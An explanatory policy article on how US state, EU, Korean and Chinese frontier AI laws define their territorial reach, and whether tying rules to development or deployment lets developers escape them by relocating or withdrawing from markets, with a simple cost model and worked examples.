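# Regulating AI where it is built or where it is released: the scope of state and national rules, and whether developers move to avoid them

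## What a rule can attach to, and the ways a company can escape it

A law's territorial scope determines whom it binds and what link to the territory they must have. In AI laws, that link can be developing a model inside the territory, offering one to people there, or some combination of the two. California, New York and the European Union all have laws on the most capable AI models, but the laws differ on this point. The link determines which companies must comply and what a company would have to do to escape the law. This matters because legislators who propose strict rules regularly hear that developers will leave, and whether leaving would help a developer depends on the link the law uses.

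### How developers make and sell a model

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A computer has the model predict missing words in a huge body of text and corrects it as it goes. The model develops an internal representation of language that it can use for many tasks it wasn't trained on. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for particular uses. Another company can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model. US state laws single out "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

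Training a model takes staff, data and computing, which can be in three different places. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent remote access to data centers because building them costs so much. An engineer in one state can therefore start a training run at a data center in another. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model to data centers near its customers, who may be anywhere with an internet connection. The company itself may be legally formed in yet another state.

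Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good example of a company spread across jurisdictions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a sale of shares to the US public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), it planned to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee. A deal with Amazon was to add capacity in Europe and Asia for running its models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) links that expansion to customers in regulated industries, who often have to keep their data in a particular country or region. Anthropic has also expressed interest in data centers in orbit, which would be outside any state's territory.

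A training run also doesn't have to happen in one place. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, training a large system required chips at a single site. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes how Microsoft had, by November 2025, connected a data center in Atlanta to its Wisconsin site over a dedicated network so that it could train one model across buildings in different states. A model may now have two or three training locations.

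### The facts a law can attach to

A legislature can pick any of these facts, or several of them, as the link that brings a company under its law:

- The place of training: the computing for the training run happened in the territory. A developer that rents its computing can rent it somewhere else next time. On the other hand, a data center gives the government a second company to deal with, and Heim and colleagues propose putting duties on the owners, who can measure how much computing a customer uses.
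- The place of the staff: the people who design the model and run its training work in the territory.
- The seat of the company. This can mean the state of incorporation, under whose law the company exists, or the state of its head office. For Anthropic those are Delaware and California.
- Doing business in the territory. This is broader than selling the model there. A sales office might be enough, or local customers for some unrelated product.
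- Offering the model to local users, whether directly or through another firm that has built the model into its own product.
- Local effects: someone in the territory suffers harm from the model, wherever the developer built or sold it.

What a law regulates and what ties it to a territory are separate questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. A legislature that agreed would still have to say which large developers it means: those with laboratories in the state, those with customers there, or any that do business there. In US state bills, the answer is often in the definition of "developer". MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* notes that these definitions determine whether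 duties begin when a company builds a system or only once someone puts it to use.

### Four developers under four kinds of rule

Most of the argument over scope concerns where a company builds a model and where it offers it, which allows four kinds of rule. A development rule applies when a company trains or otherwise builds a model in the jurisdiction. A deployment rule applies when a company offers a model to people in the jurisdiction, or people there use it, wherever the company built it. An either-or rule applies when either condition is met. The fourth kind applies only when both are met.

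New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates, wholly or partly, in the state, and any one of these activities is enough. California's SB 53 has no express geographic limit of this kind, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The table shows which of four hypothetical developers each kind of rule would cover if a single state adopted it.

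| Developer | Development rule | Deployment rule | Either-or rule | Rule requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds in the state and sells there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builds in the state, but only uses the model internally or only sells it elsewhere | Yes | No, unless internal use counts as deployment | Yes | No, unless internal use counts as deployment |
| Builds elsewhere and sells in the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |
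| Builds elsewhere and sells only elsewhere | No | No | No | No |

A company that both builds and sells in the state must comply under any of the four rules, so the choice of scope doesn't affect it unless it moves. The choice matters for developers that only build or only sell there. Under a development rule, an outside developer can sell to the state's residents without the duties that bind its local competitor. A deployment rule binds both of them, but not a laboratory in the state whose customers are all abroad. A rule that applies to companies doing either activity in the state covers both the outside seller and that laboratory, while a rule that applies only to companies doing both covers neither.

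None of the four covers a developer that builds and sells only elsewhere. A law that attached to local effects could cover such a developer, for instance if criminals used its model to attack a hospital in the state. The state would then have to enforce its law against a company that may have no office, staff or bank account within its reach.

In the table's conditional entries, internal use means a developer's own use of a model it has not released to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define "internal deployment" as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system exists but is not yet doing any work. One of their examples of internal deployment is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request and which companies often use in their own research.

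The employees who use such a model are people in the state, so on a natural reading of "use" a deployment rule could cover them, though much depends on how the statute defines deployment. Kwon and Casper find that California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and add separate duties for internal use, while in the EU's AI Act "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use. They also find that the line between development and deployment is hard to draw in practice. A company can gradually come to rely every day on a model it was testing, without any moment that a regulator could call deployment, and a model that helps to write its successor is in use and in development at the same time.

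### Moving, withdrawing and the other responses

To escape a rule, a company has to change where it builds or sells, which moves it to a different row in the table. Suppose it starts in the top row, building and selling in the state.

A company that moves its development work out of the state and keeps selling there escapes a development rule but not a deployment rule. If it instead stays and stops selling there, it escapes a deployment rule, provided its internal use does not count as deployment, but not a development rule. Either step is enough to escape a rule that requires both development and deployment in the state. To escape a rule that applies to either one, the company has to take both steps.

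Regulatory flight is moving AI work, staff, computing or a company's seat to another jurisdiction to escape a rule. Market withdrawal is declining to offer a product in a jurisdiction to escape its rule, without moving any work. Only a company that controls access to its model can withdraw it. Once a developer has published the model file for anyone to download, it can no longer keep the model out of a particular state.

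Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* considers the most complete form of flight, in which a developer tries to move beyond the US government's reach. The developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, because if it kept renting from American data center owners, the government could still pressure it through them. Redwood Research expects the president to block the attempt. Shipping controlled chips out of the country is an export, which the president can forbid, and an emergency-powers statute lets the president freeze the transactions a move would need.

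That is a forecast about political will as much as a reading of the law, and it concerns the national border. California has no comparable power over a developer that rents its next computing capacity in Texas. A developer can also leave gradually, by keeping its existing operations in place and starting each new project elsewhere.

Changing only the company's legal seat is far cheaper than any of this, but it achieves far less. If Anthropic reincorporated in Nevada, its duties under Delaware law could change. Delaware currently requires it, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. But its engineers, rented computing and customers would stay where they were, and the four kinds of rule depend on those locations. A law that applied to companies doing business in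 the state would also still apply. Reincorporating lets a company escape only those laws that apply because of where it is incorporated. Moving the head office goes a little further, since some staff would presumably move too, but a development rule would still cover any building work that stayed behind.

AI policy writers use "regulatory flight" to mean different things. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for safety standards on the most capable models, lists it as an open problem and uses it to mean companies moving their activities to places with less onerous rules. The paper suggests regulating which models people in a jurisdiction can use, which is in effect a deployment rule. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) use the term for companies that leave the UK market rather than comply, a risk they attribute to the market's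 limited size. In *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), Chappidi and Singh use it for organizations that choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules, which can happen without anything moving. To assess a claim that a law caused "flight", readers need to know which of these happened. A company that sold a chatbot everywhere except Britain would count for Ritchie and colleagues, even if none of its engineers had relocated.

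A company can also stay in the market by making a separate version for it, perhaps with a feature switched off or extra safeguards, and selling the ordinary version elsewhere. This works when the rule covers what the product does, but it helps little when the duty falls on the company as a whole, such as a duty to publish a safety plan. The company can also comply, and some companies that do then follow the strict rule in other places too. Scholars call this the California effect or the Brussels effect, after the two governments best known for it.

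Finally, a company can threaten to leave. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have already tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation. Milder statements can have a similar effect. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with minimal oversight, and it told a British consultation on copyright that companies decide strategically where to train their models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites both remarks as part of an industry case against safety rules. Neither remark is an outright threat, but a legislator could easily take it as one. Talking about leaving is much cheaper than moving, and it may persuade a legislature to soften a bill before anyone has to comply with it. It can work even against a deployment rule, because legislators worry about jobs and tax revenue whatever kind of rule they are considering. But a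 developer that moved and kept its customers in the state would still have to comply with that rule.

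## What current laws say about location

Four US states (California, New York, Connecticut and Illinois) have enacted laws regulating developers of frontier models. The laws describe the companies they cover in nearly identical words but differ on what a company has to do in the state before the law applies.

### The companies covered and when their duties begin

California's law came first, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both thresholds apply regardless of where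 the data centers or customers are.

Most of the duties apply before a model is released. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that covers how it secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the office a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. The main duty tied to release is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it makes a new model available to others.

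California's Attorney General enforces these duties by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only large developers can owe that penalty, so the law gives smaller frontier developers duties but does not fine them for violations. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves. SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes.

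### California: no territorial wording

SB 53 does not mention California in its definition of a frontier developer or in its definition of "deploy", which covers making a model available to a third party anywhere. Read literally, the law would require a company that trained and sold its models only in Japan to send California quarterly summaries of its internal risks.

The legislature almost certainly did not mean that, but its actual intent is less clear. Some California AI laws have a territorial link. According to the official digest printed with SB 53, a law on disclosing training data applies to systems "made publicly available to Californians for use", but SB 53 itself has no such phrase.

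If a state law doesn't say whether it covers events outside the state, a court would probably presume that it doesn't, unless the law's language, purpose or history shows that the legislature wanted it to. The California Supreme Court used this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) when it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime that nonresident employees had worked in other states, even though their employer was based in California.

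To apply the presumption to SB 53, a court must decide which event each duty regulates. If a duty regulates the release of a model, it covers a developer with Californian customers wherever the developer works. If it regulates internal use, a developer whose staff and computers are all in Texas has a decent argument that California's law doesn't apply. The duty to publish a framework is the hardest to place, because a failure to publish could happen at the head office, where someone should have written the document, or in California, where people should have been able to read it. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, which favors the wider reading.

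SB 53 does not explicitly exempt a developer that leaves California but keeps customers there. Such a developer would have to rely on the presumption to contest each duty separately.

### New York: three activities, any one of them enough

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Any one of these activities is enough, and the act adds operating to the usual two, developing and deploying.

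New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet. The amendment substantially changed who is covered. The first version defined large developers by their spending on computing and covered some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version kept the first version's territorial clause.

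New York's location clause applies to models, while SB 53's definitions apply to companies. Suppose a San Francisco developer sells one model in New York and keeps a second, stronger one for its own researchers in California. New York's law covers the first model, but it covers the second only if someone develops or operates it at least partly in New York. Otherwise, the developer could reasonably leave the second model out of the framework it publishes under New York's law. SB 53 requires the framework to cover both.

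The RAISE Act's duties for covered models are close to those in California's SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Unlike SB 53, it also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York until it files a disclosure statement listing its owners and its offices in the state, and pays its share of the regulator's costs. A company that planned to train in New York would therefore have to file before training began. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can fine a company $1,000 for each day it goes without filing. For violations of the main duties, the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

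The law defines "deploy" much as California's does. It does not define "develop" or "operate", and it sets no minimum for "in part". Several ordinary situations are therefore uncertain:

- A researcher who lives in Brooklyn works remotely for a California laboratory and writes some of the code for a training run. The developer has arguably developed the model partly in New York.
- A data center near Buffalo supplies a tenth of the chips for a run that otherwise takes place in Texas. Here the case for coverage is stronger, since some of the training itself happened in the state.
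- A server in New York runs the model for customers in Ohio. On an ordinary reading the model is operating in New York, though nobody there uses it.
- A New York bank downloads a published model and runs it on its own machines. The model is operating in the state even if its developer has never dealt with anyone there.

Read literally, the clause covers all four, because even a small part counts. Not all lawyers read it so broadly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which omits two of the three activities. The new office can make rules implementing the law and could use that power to set a minimum level of activity in the state. The question doesn't matter for a company that sells a chatbot nationwide, since selling in New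 York is enough for the law to apply. It does matter for internal models, and for developers that might close a small New York office or move a remote employee to stay outside the law.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could also protect the law from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state laws burdening trade between states.

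### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois borrowed New York's phrase but applied it more narrowly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". Those words appear only in the section on that statement. The sections on safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers have no territorial wording. As written, either development or deployment in Illinois is enough to trigger the disclosure requirement, while the act's other requirements are as open-ended about location as SB 53.

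Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the in-state wording as a condition for the whole law. That reading would make sense of the statute, because it would be odd to demand an annual audit from a company that doesn't have to file its name and address. But the drafting history is evidence against it, since Illinois legislators had New York's general scope clause available as a model and did not copy it. The section also uses different wording for the duty to file, which applies to activity "in whole or in part" in Illinois, and the fine for not filing, which applies to activity "in this State". A developer with one employee in Chicago could argue that it must file the statement but can't be fined for failing to do so.

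Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. The disclosure statement is due from January 1, 2027. The safety framework and an annual audit by an independent third party, the law's main novelty, are due from January 1, 2028. The developer has to give its auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. If the wide reading is right, Illinois can in effect require a San Francisco laboratory to open its records there to an auditor. The Attorney General enforces the main duties, with the same maximum penalties as in New York.

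The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead defines a frontier developer as a person "doing business in the state" who trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, or who intends to. The definition doesn't depend on what the company does with the model. A developer that sold some other service to Connecticut customers could be covered as soon as it decided on a large enough training run, even if it had never released anything. The frontier section doesn't specify how much business is enough.

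The duties are light by comparison. Frontier developers must tell safety staff about their rights and protect those who report catastrophic risks, and large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027. The Attorney General can seek court orders and up to $1,000 per violation. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act on May 27, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). The frontier section took effect on October 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI system design and risk-management regulation in Act Concerning Online Safety*.

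Elsewhere in the same act, Connecticut's rules for companion chatbots protect people who use them "within the state". The act's protections for a company's staff depend instead on the company, and do not require the staff to work in Connecticut.

| Law | Link to the state | Duties that don't wait for release | In force | Maximum penalty the Attorney General can seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None in the text | Framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
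| New York, RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Disclosure statement, framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York for the disclosure statement; none in the text for other duties | As in New York, plus audits and whistleblower protection | From January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
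| Connecticut, frontier section | Developer does business in the state | Whistleblower protection | Since October 1, 2026 | $1,000 per violation |

### How far the state laws agree

The agreement on who is covered is partly deliberate. According to the National Law Review, New York's governor negotiated the switch to a $500 million revenue test to match California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Capitol News Illinois reported the signing of SB 315 as a step toward a national framework led by the states in the absence of a federal one.

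According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws share "the same core regulatory template". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as adding to "an emerging patchwork". The first description fits the texts better, at least for the largest duty. All three laws require a framework on the same ten topics, in the same order and mostly in the same words, so a developer could write one document for all of them. The laws differ in their additional requirements. A company may report an incident to California after two weeks but must report it to New York and Illinois within three days, and only Illinois requires an audit.

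Because these state laws are so similar, a developer gains less by avoiding any one of them. If it avoided New York's law, California and Illinois would still require nearly the same framework from it. The laws differ most in their territorial clauses, but those differences matter little to a developer with customers in all four states, since each law would apply to it on some basis.

### The European Union: release, with an exclusion for what comes before

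The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models based on where they are released. Article 2 applies the law to providers who place these models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether or not the provider charges for it. A provider outside the EU may have to deal with regulators through an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that, as the law firm Freshfields explains, carries out the provider's obligations on its behalf.

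Article 2 applies more broadly to AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. It covers a provider or user outside the Union if people in the Union use the system's output. It would cover an American firm that ranked job applications on a computer in Ohio and emailed the ranking to an employer in Munich. Without that clause, a company could avoid the Act by running its software abroad and sending only the results into the Union. The clause does not mention general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a developer merely because text its model generated ends up in Europe.

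Two exclusions limit how the Act applies to research and development. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as long as that remains their only purpose. The second covers any research, testing or development before a company places the product on the market or puts it into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

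As a result, the Act's model duties would not apply to a laboratory in Paris that trained a frontier model and kept it for its own researchers, but they would all apply to a laboratory in San Francisco that sold such a model to Parisians. However, the Act counts supply for a company's own use as "putting into service", so an internal coding assistant that the Paris laboratory built on its model might be a system in service, even though the model had never reached the market. Lawyers disagree about how much internal activity the exclusion protects.

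A law that takes effect when a model is released can also impose duties that cover earlier development. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it trained the model, even if training finished months earlier on another continent. Delaying the European launch postpones this requirement, but training outside the EU doesn't remove it.

### South Korea and China

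South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is broader than a rule that covers only models offered in Korea, since a company might affect Korean users through a product that someone else sells them. The act also requires larger foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a local representative.

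China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are narrower than the EU's rule. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory in Beijing whose only customers were abroad would fall outside them. The measures also provide for technical countermeasures, in practice blocking, against foreign services that reach the Chinese public and break the rules. The government can block a service without reaching the company's offices or bank accounts.

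### Two developers under these clauses

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, sells its Claude models across the United States and Europe. It has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it accepts that it is a large frontier developer. All four state laws and the EU's AI Act apply to any Claude model on general sale, however the ambiguities above are resolved. China's measures don't apply, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

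The laws would differ more in how they treat an unreleased model that Anthropic used only internally. SB 53 would cover it, and the presumption against applying state law outside the state would not prevent this if the staff using the model were in San Francisco. Connecticut's protections for staff would apply too. Coverage in New York would depend on whether some part of the model's development or operation took place there, and a few employees with access to it in a New York office could be enough. Illinois's SB 315, read literally, would also cover it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would not apply until Anthropic placed the model on the European market.

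DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes its models for anyone to download and also runs a chatbot and a paid service. The first obstacle to covering it is the size of its models, not its location. Its technical report on the V3 model of December 2024 gives 37 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses at each step, and 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of training text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so V3 fell outside all four state laws, however many Americans used it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model depends on what a model can do and sets no minimum for training computation, so the Act can cover a model of that size once DeepSeek offers it in Europe. Article 2 exempts much open-source software, but the exemption is for systems and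 doesn't mention models.

If a later DeepSeek model passed 10^26 operations, the state laws would begin to apply. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all define deployment to include making a model available for "use, modification, copying", which clearly covers publishing it for download. The duties would stay with DeepSeek rather than pass to American companies that hosted the model, since Davis Wright Tremaine notes that firms that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Whether DeepSeek counted as a large developer could depend on the revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund its founder also controls, because the revenue test includes affiliates under common control.

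DeepSeek could block New Yorkers from using its chatbot, but it could not recall the copies of its model that they had already downloaded. Those copies would keep running in the state, so the law would arguably still cover the model. New York's Attorney General would then have to collect a penalty from a company in Hangzhou that may have no assets in New York.

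## The case for tying rules to the market: moving away gains nothing

If a law applies to every model offered to Californians, a developer can't avoid it by moving its engineers to Texas unless it also gives up its customers in California, the most populous state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, made much the same argument when OpenAI warned that the bill would drive companies out of the state.

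Supporters conclude that a state with a large market can regulate strictly without driving developers away. This works only if customers stay in the state, as they nearly always do, and if serving them is worth more to a developer than compliance costs. Whether the second condition holds depends on the state and the rule.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The usual fear about strict regulation is a "race to the bottom", in which governments keep lowering their standards to avoid losing business to one another. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays on globalization, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined this idea dispute it. The political scientist David Vogel went further in *Trading Up* (1995), arguing that trade can push standards upward, which he called the California effect.

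His main example was car exhaust, in a passage Josephson quotes at length in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In 1970 Congress let California set stricter emission limits than the rest of the country. Twenty years later it tightened the national limits to match California's, let California go further again, and allowed other states to choose either standard. By 1994 twelve eastern states were asking for California's. The limits applied to cars sold in California, so it made no difference that most car factories were outside the state all along.

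The evidence for a general effect is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012), found a pattern consistent with it among developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets. Fredriksson and Millimet, in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002), studied pollution-control costs in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two results are compatible if the effect depends on selling a product in the strict market. Pollution-control costs depend largely on how factories run, and California's factory rules don't apply to a factory in Ohio.

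The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Her later article *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules become global ones:

- Market size. What matters is how much a company would lose by leaving, compared with what it can sell elsewhere. EU rules on recycling old cars barely affected American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but they did change what Japanese and Korean carmakers did.
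- Regulatory capacity. The government needs expert staff and real sanctions, above all the power to shut a company that breaks the rules out of the market.
- Strict standards. The government has to want stricter rules than other governments do, since a company that meets the strictest rule will usually have met the lenient ones too.
- Targets that cannot be moved, which Bradford calls inelastic. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial center. Consumers are unlikely to leave Europe because of a product safety rule.
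- Non-divisibility. It must be impractical or uneconomic for the company to follow one standard in the strict market and another elsewhere. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a regulator that blocks a merger blocks it everywhere.

Bradford explains that a jurisdiction that meets the other four conditions can regulate foreign companies in their dealings with it, but only non-divisibility leads those companies to follow its rule worldwide. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she says this condition is analytically the most important in her theory. But a legislator who only wants to know whether companies will leave can set it aside, because a company can stay in the market under a deployment rule even if it sells a laxer version everywhere else.

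Bradford thinks the EU's power to export its rules comes from its ability to offer "conditional access to its large and valuable market" (in her 2020 book, quoted by Josephson). She contrasts this with human rights, where the EU has no product to turn away. It cares about human rights and has the staff to promote them, but it has had little success in exporting its norms to North Africa or the Middle East.

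In AI, training can move much as capital can, while users, like Bradford's consumers, mostly stay where they are. Josephson expected a rule about models "built in California" to be easy to evade. When he wrote, Google listed no data centers in California but had two in Nevada and one in Oregon. He also thought OpenAI would probably leave San Francisco if a new office cost less than compliance. He preferred a rule that kept models above a certain size out of the state unless they had the required safeguards, because a developer could not get around that by moving. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar distinction for Europe. They thought research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act covered research and development directly, whether or not a product reached the market.

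Some business customers, though, can sometimes take their purchases elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a hedge fund, which might do so if European rules made a financial product more expensive. A bank with offices in New York and Texas could perhaps buy a model through its Texas office and use it there. A developer that left a regulated market would therefore lose slightly less than its current sales there, especially if it sells mostly to large companies.

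Bradford thinks earlier scholars took too narrow a view of the California effect by limiting it mostly to product standards and largely excluding production standards, which are rules about how a company makes something. This matters because most duties in the frontier AI laws concern how a developer works, such as how it assesses risks and secures its models. But a government can make a production duty a condition of sale, as the EU does with its requirement to document training.

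### What it costs to comply, move or withdraw

Four quantities are enough to compare the developer's options under each kind of rule. All of them are totals over the same period, say five years:

- Cr is the cost of complying for the models it releases in the state.
- Cu is the cost of complying for models it builds in the state but does not release there, including those it only uses internally.
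- R is the cost of moving its development work out of the state.
- S is the profit it makes from the state's market, before any compliance costs.

The comparison assumes that the developer starts out building and selling in the state, that it moves all its development work if it leaves, and that internal use doesn't count as deployment. It also assumes that the developer obeys the laws that apply to it.

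Under a development rule, staying costs the developer Cr + Cu. Moving costs R, and the developer can still sell in the state without any duties under the rule, so it moves if Cr + Cu exceeds R. S does not affect the decision, so even an enormous market does not discourage developers from moving.

A deployment rule applies to any developer that sells in the market it covers, wherever the developer is based. Moving therefore saves nothing, since a developer that moved and kept selling there would pay for the move and still have to pay to comply. The developer withdraws from the market if complying would cost more than withdrawing.

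An either-or rule leaves a developer two ways to lower its compliance costs. Moving while continuing to sell costs R + Cr, which is cheaper than staying if Cu exceeds R. Moving and withdrawing costs R + S, which is cheaper than staying if Cr + Cu exceeds R + S. If both conditions hold, the developer chooses the cheaper option, which is to keep selling if S exceeds Cr. Withdrawing without moving is pointless, because the rule would still apply to everything the developer built in the state.

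If a rule applies only to models that are both developed and released in the state, a developer can comply (at cost Cr), move its development elsewhere (R) or withdraw from the state's market (S). Its cost is the lowest of the three. Cu doesn't count, because the rule doesn't cover models that the developer never releases in the state.

Some invented figures show how much the wording can matter. Suppose Cr is $600 million, Cu is $300 million and R is $500 million, and the developer would make $1,200 million from a large state and $20 million from a small one. The table gives the developer's cheapest choice in each case.

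| Rule | Large state (S = $1,200m) | Small state (S = $20m) |
|---|---|---|
| Development rule | Moves and keeps selling, for $500m. Complying would cost $900m | Moves and keeps selling, for $500m |
| Deployment rule | Stays and complies, for $600m. Withdrawing would cost $1,200m | Stays and withdraws, for $20m |
| Either-or rule | Stays and complies, for $900m. Moving and still selling would cost $1,100m | Moves and withdraws, for $520m |
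| Rule requiring both | Moves and keeps selling, for $500m | Stays and withdraws, for $20m |

In the large state, a development rule drives the laboratory away, while a deployment rule keeps both the laboratory and the product. In the small state, the deployment rule still keeps the laboratory, but residents lose the product. Under the either-or rule, the developer stays in the large state, but the small state loses both its laboratory and its access to the model.

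With these figures, the developer would leave the market under the deployment rule if S fell below $600 million. Under the either-or rule, it would leave only if S fell below $400 million, because getting out would also mean paying for a move. If the market were worth $500 million, the developer would therefore withdraw under a deployment rule but stay and comply under an either-or rule. That result could mislead a legislature, because an either-or rule can also give the developer a reason to move. If heavy duties on unreleased models raised Cu to $700 million, complying with the either-or rule would cost $1,300 million, and the developer could save $200 million by moving away and continuing to sell. The size of the market wouldn't affect that saving, because the developer would keep selling there either way.

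A deployment rule can avoid this problem if releasing one model locally brings the whole company under the law, including its duties for unreleased models, wherever the company builds them. Moving the laboratory would then remove neither Cr nor Cu, and the developer would withdraw only if their sum exceeded S. In the large state, it would pay $900 million to keep a market worth $1,200 million. A US state with such a rule would be regulating work in other states much more openly, which invites the constitutional challenge that New York may have limited its law to avoid.

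Nobody has good real-world figures for these quantities. For the high-risk uses covered by the draft AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung put regulatory costs at up to 17 percent of the investment in a system. The US frontier laws mostly require developers to publish, report and protect staff, so for a developer with billions in revenue, Cr is probably small compared with the profit from a state like California. The argument is strongest for rules that cost this little and weakens as legislators require more.

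### Small states that act together

Small states can combine their markets by adopting the same deployment rule. Suppose 40 states did so, each worth $20 million to the developer. Withdrawing from all 40 would cost the developer $800 million, while complying would cost $600 million if a single compliance program satisfied every state. The two costs would be equal at 30 states.

This depends on the states imposing the same duties. If each state required its own tests and audit, each additional market would bring additional compliance costs, and small states would gain nothing by acting together. California, New York and Illinois avoid most of this duplication because their safety frameworks are nearly identical, but Illinois's audit remains a separate cost until another state accepts it.

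A small state can also adopt a rule after a large state does. Once the developer has spent $600 million to stay in the large state, a small state that copies the rule word for word might add $5 million in filing and legal fees. The small state's market is worth $20 million, so the developer stays. If the small state had acted first and alone, it would have lost the product. It therefore makes sense for large states to legislate first, which is roughly what happened with SB 53.

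Governments have other ways to enlarge the market a rule covers. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a law with a wide territorial scope covers a larger share of a company's sales, so the company is more likely to adopt it as its general policy. They also give the example of New Zealand, whose own regulations incorporate the EU's CE mark, a declaration that a product meets European safety rules. A company that earns the mark can therefore also sell in New Zealand at almost no extra cost.

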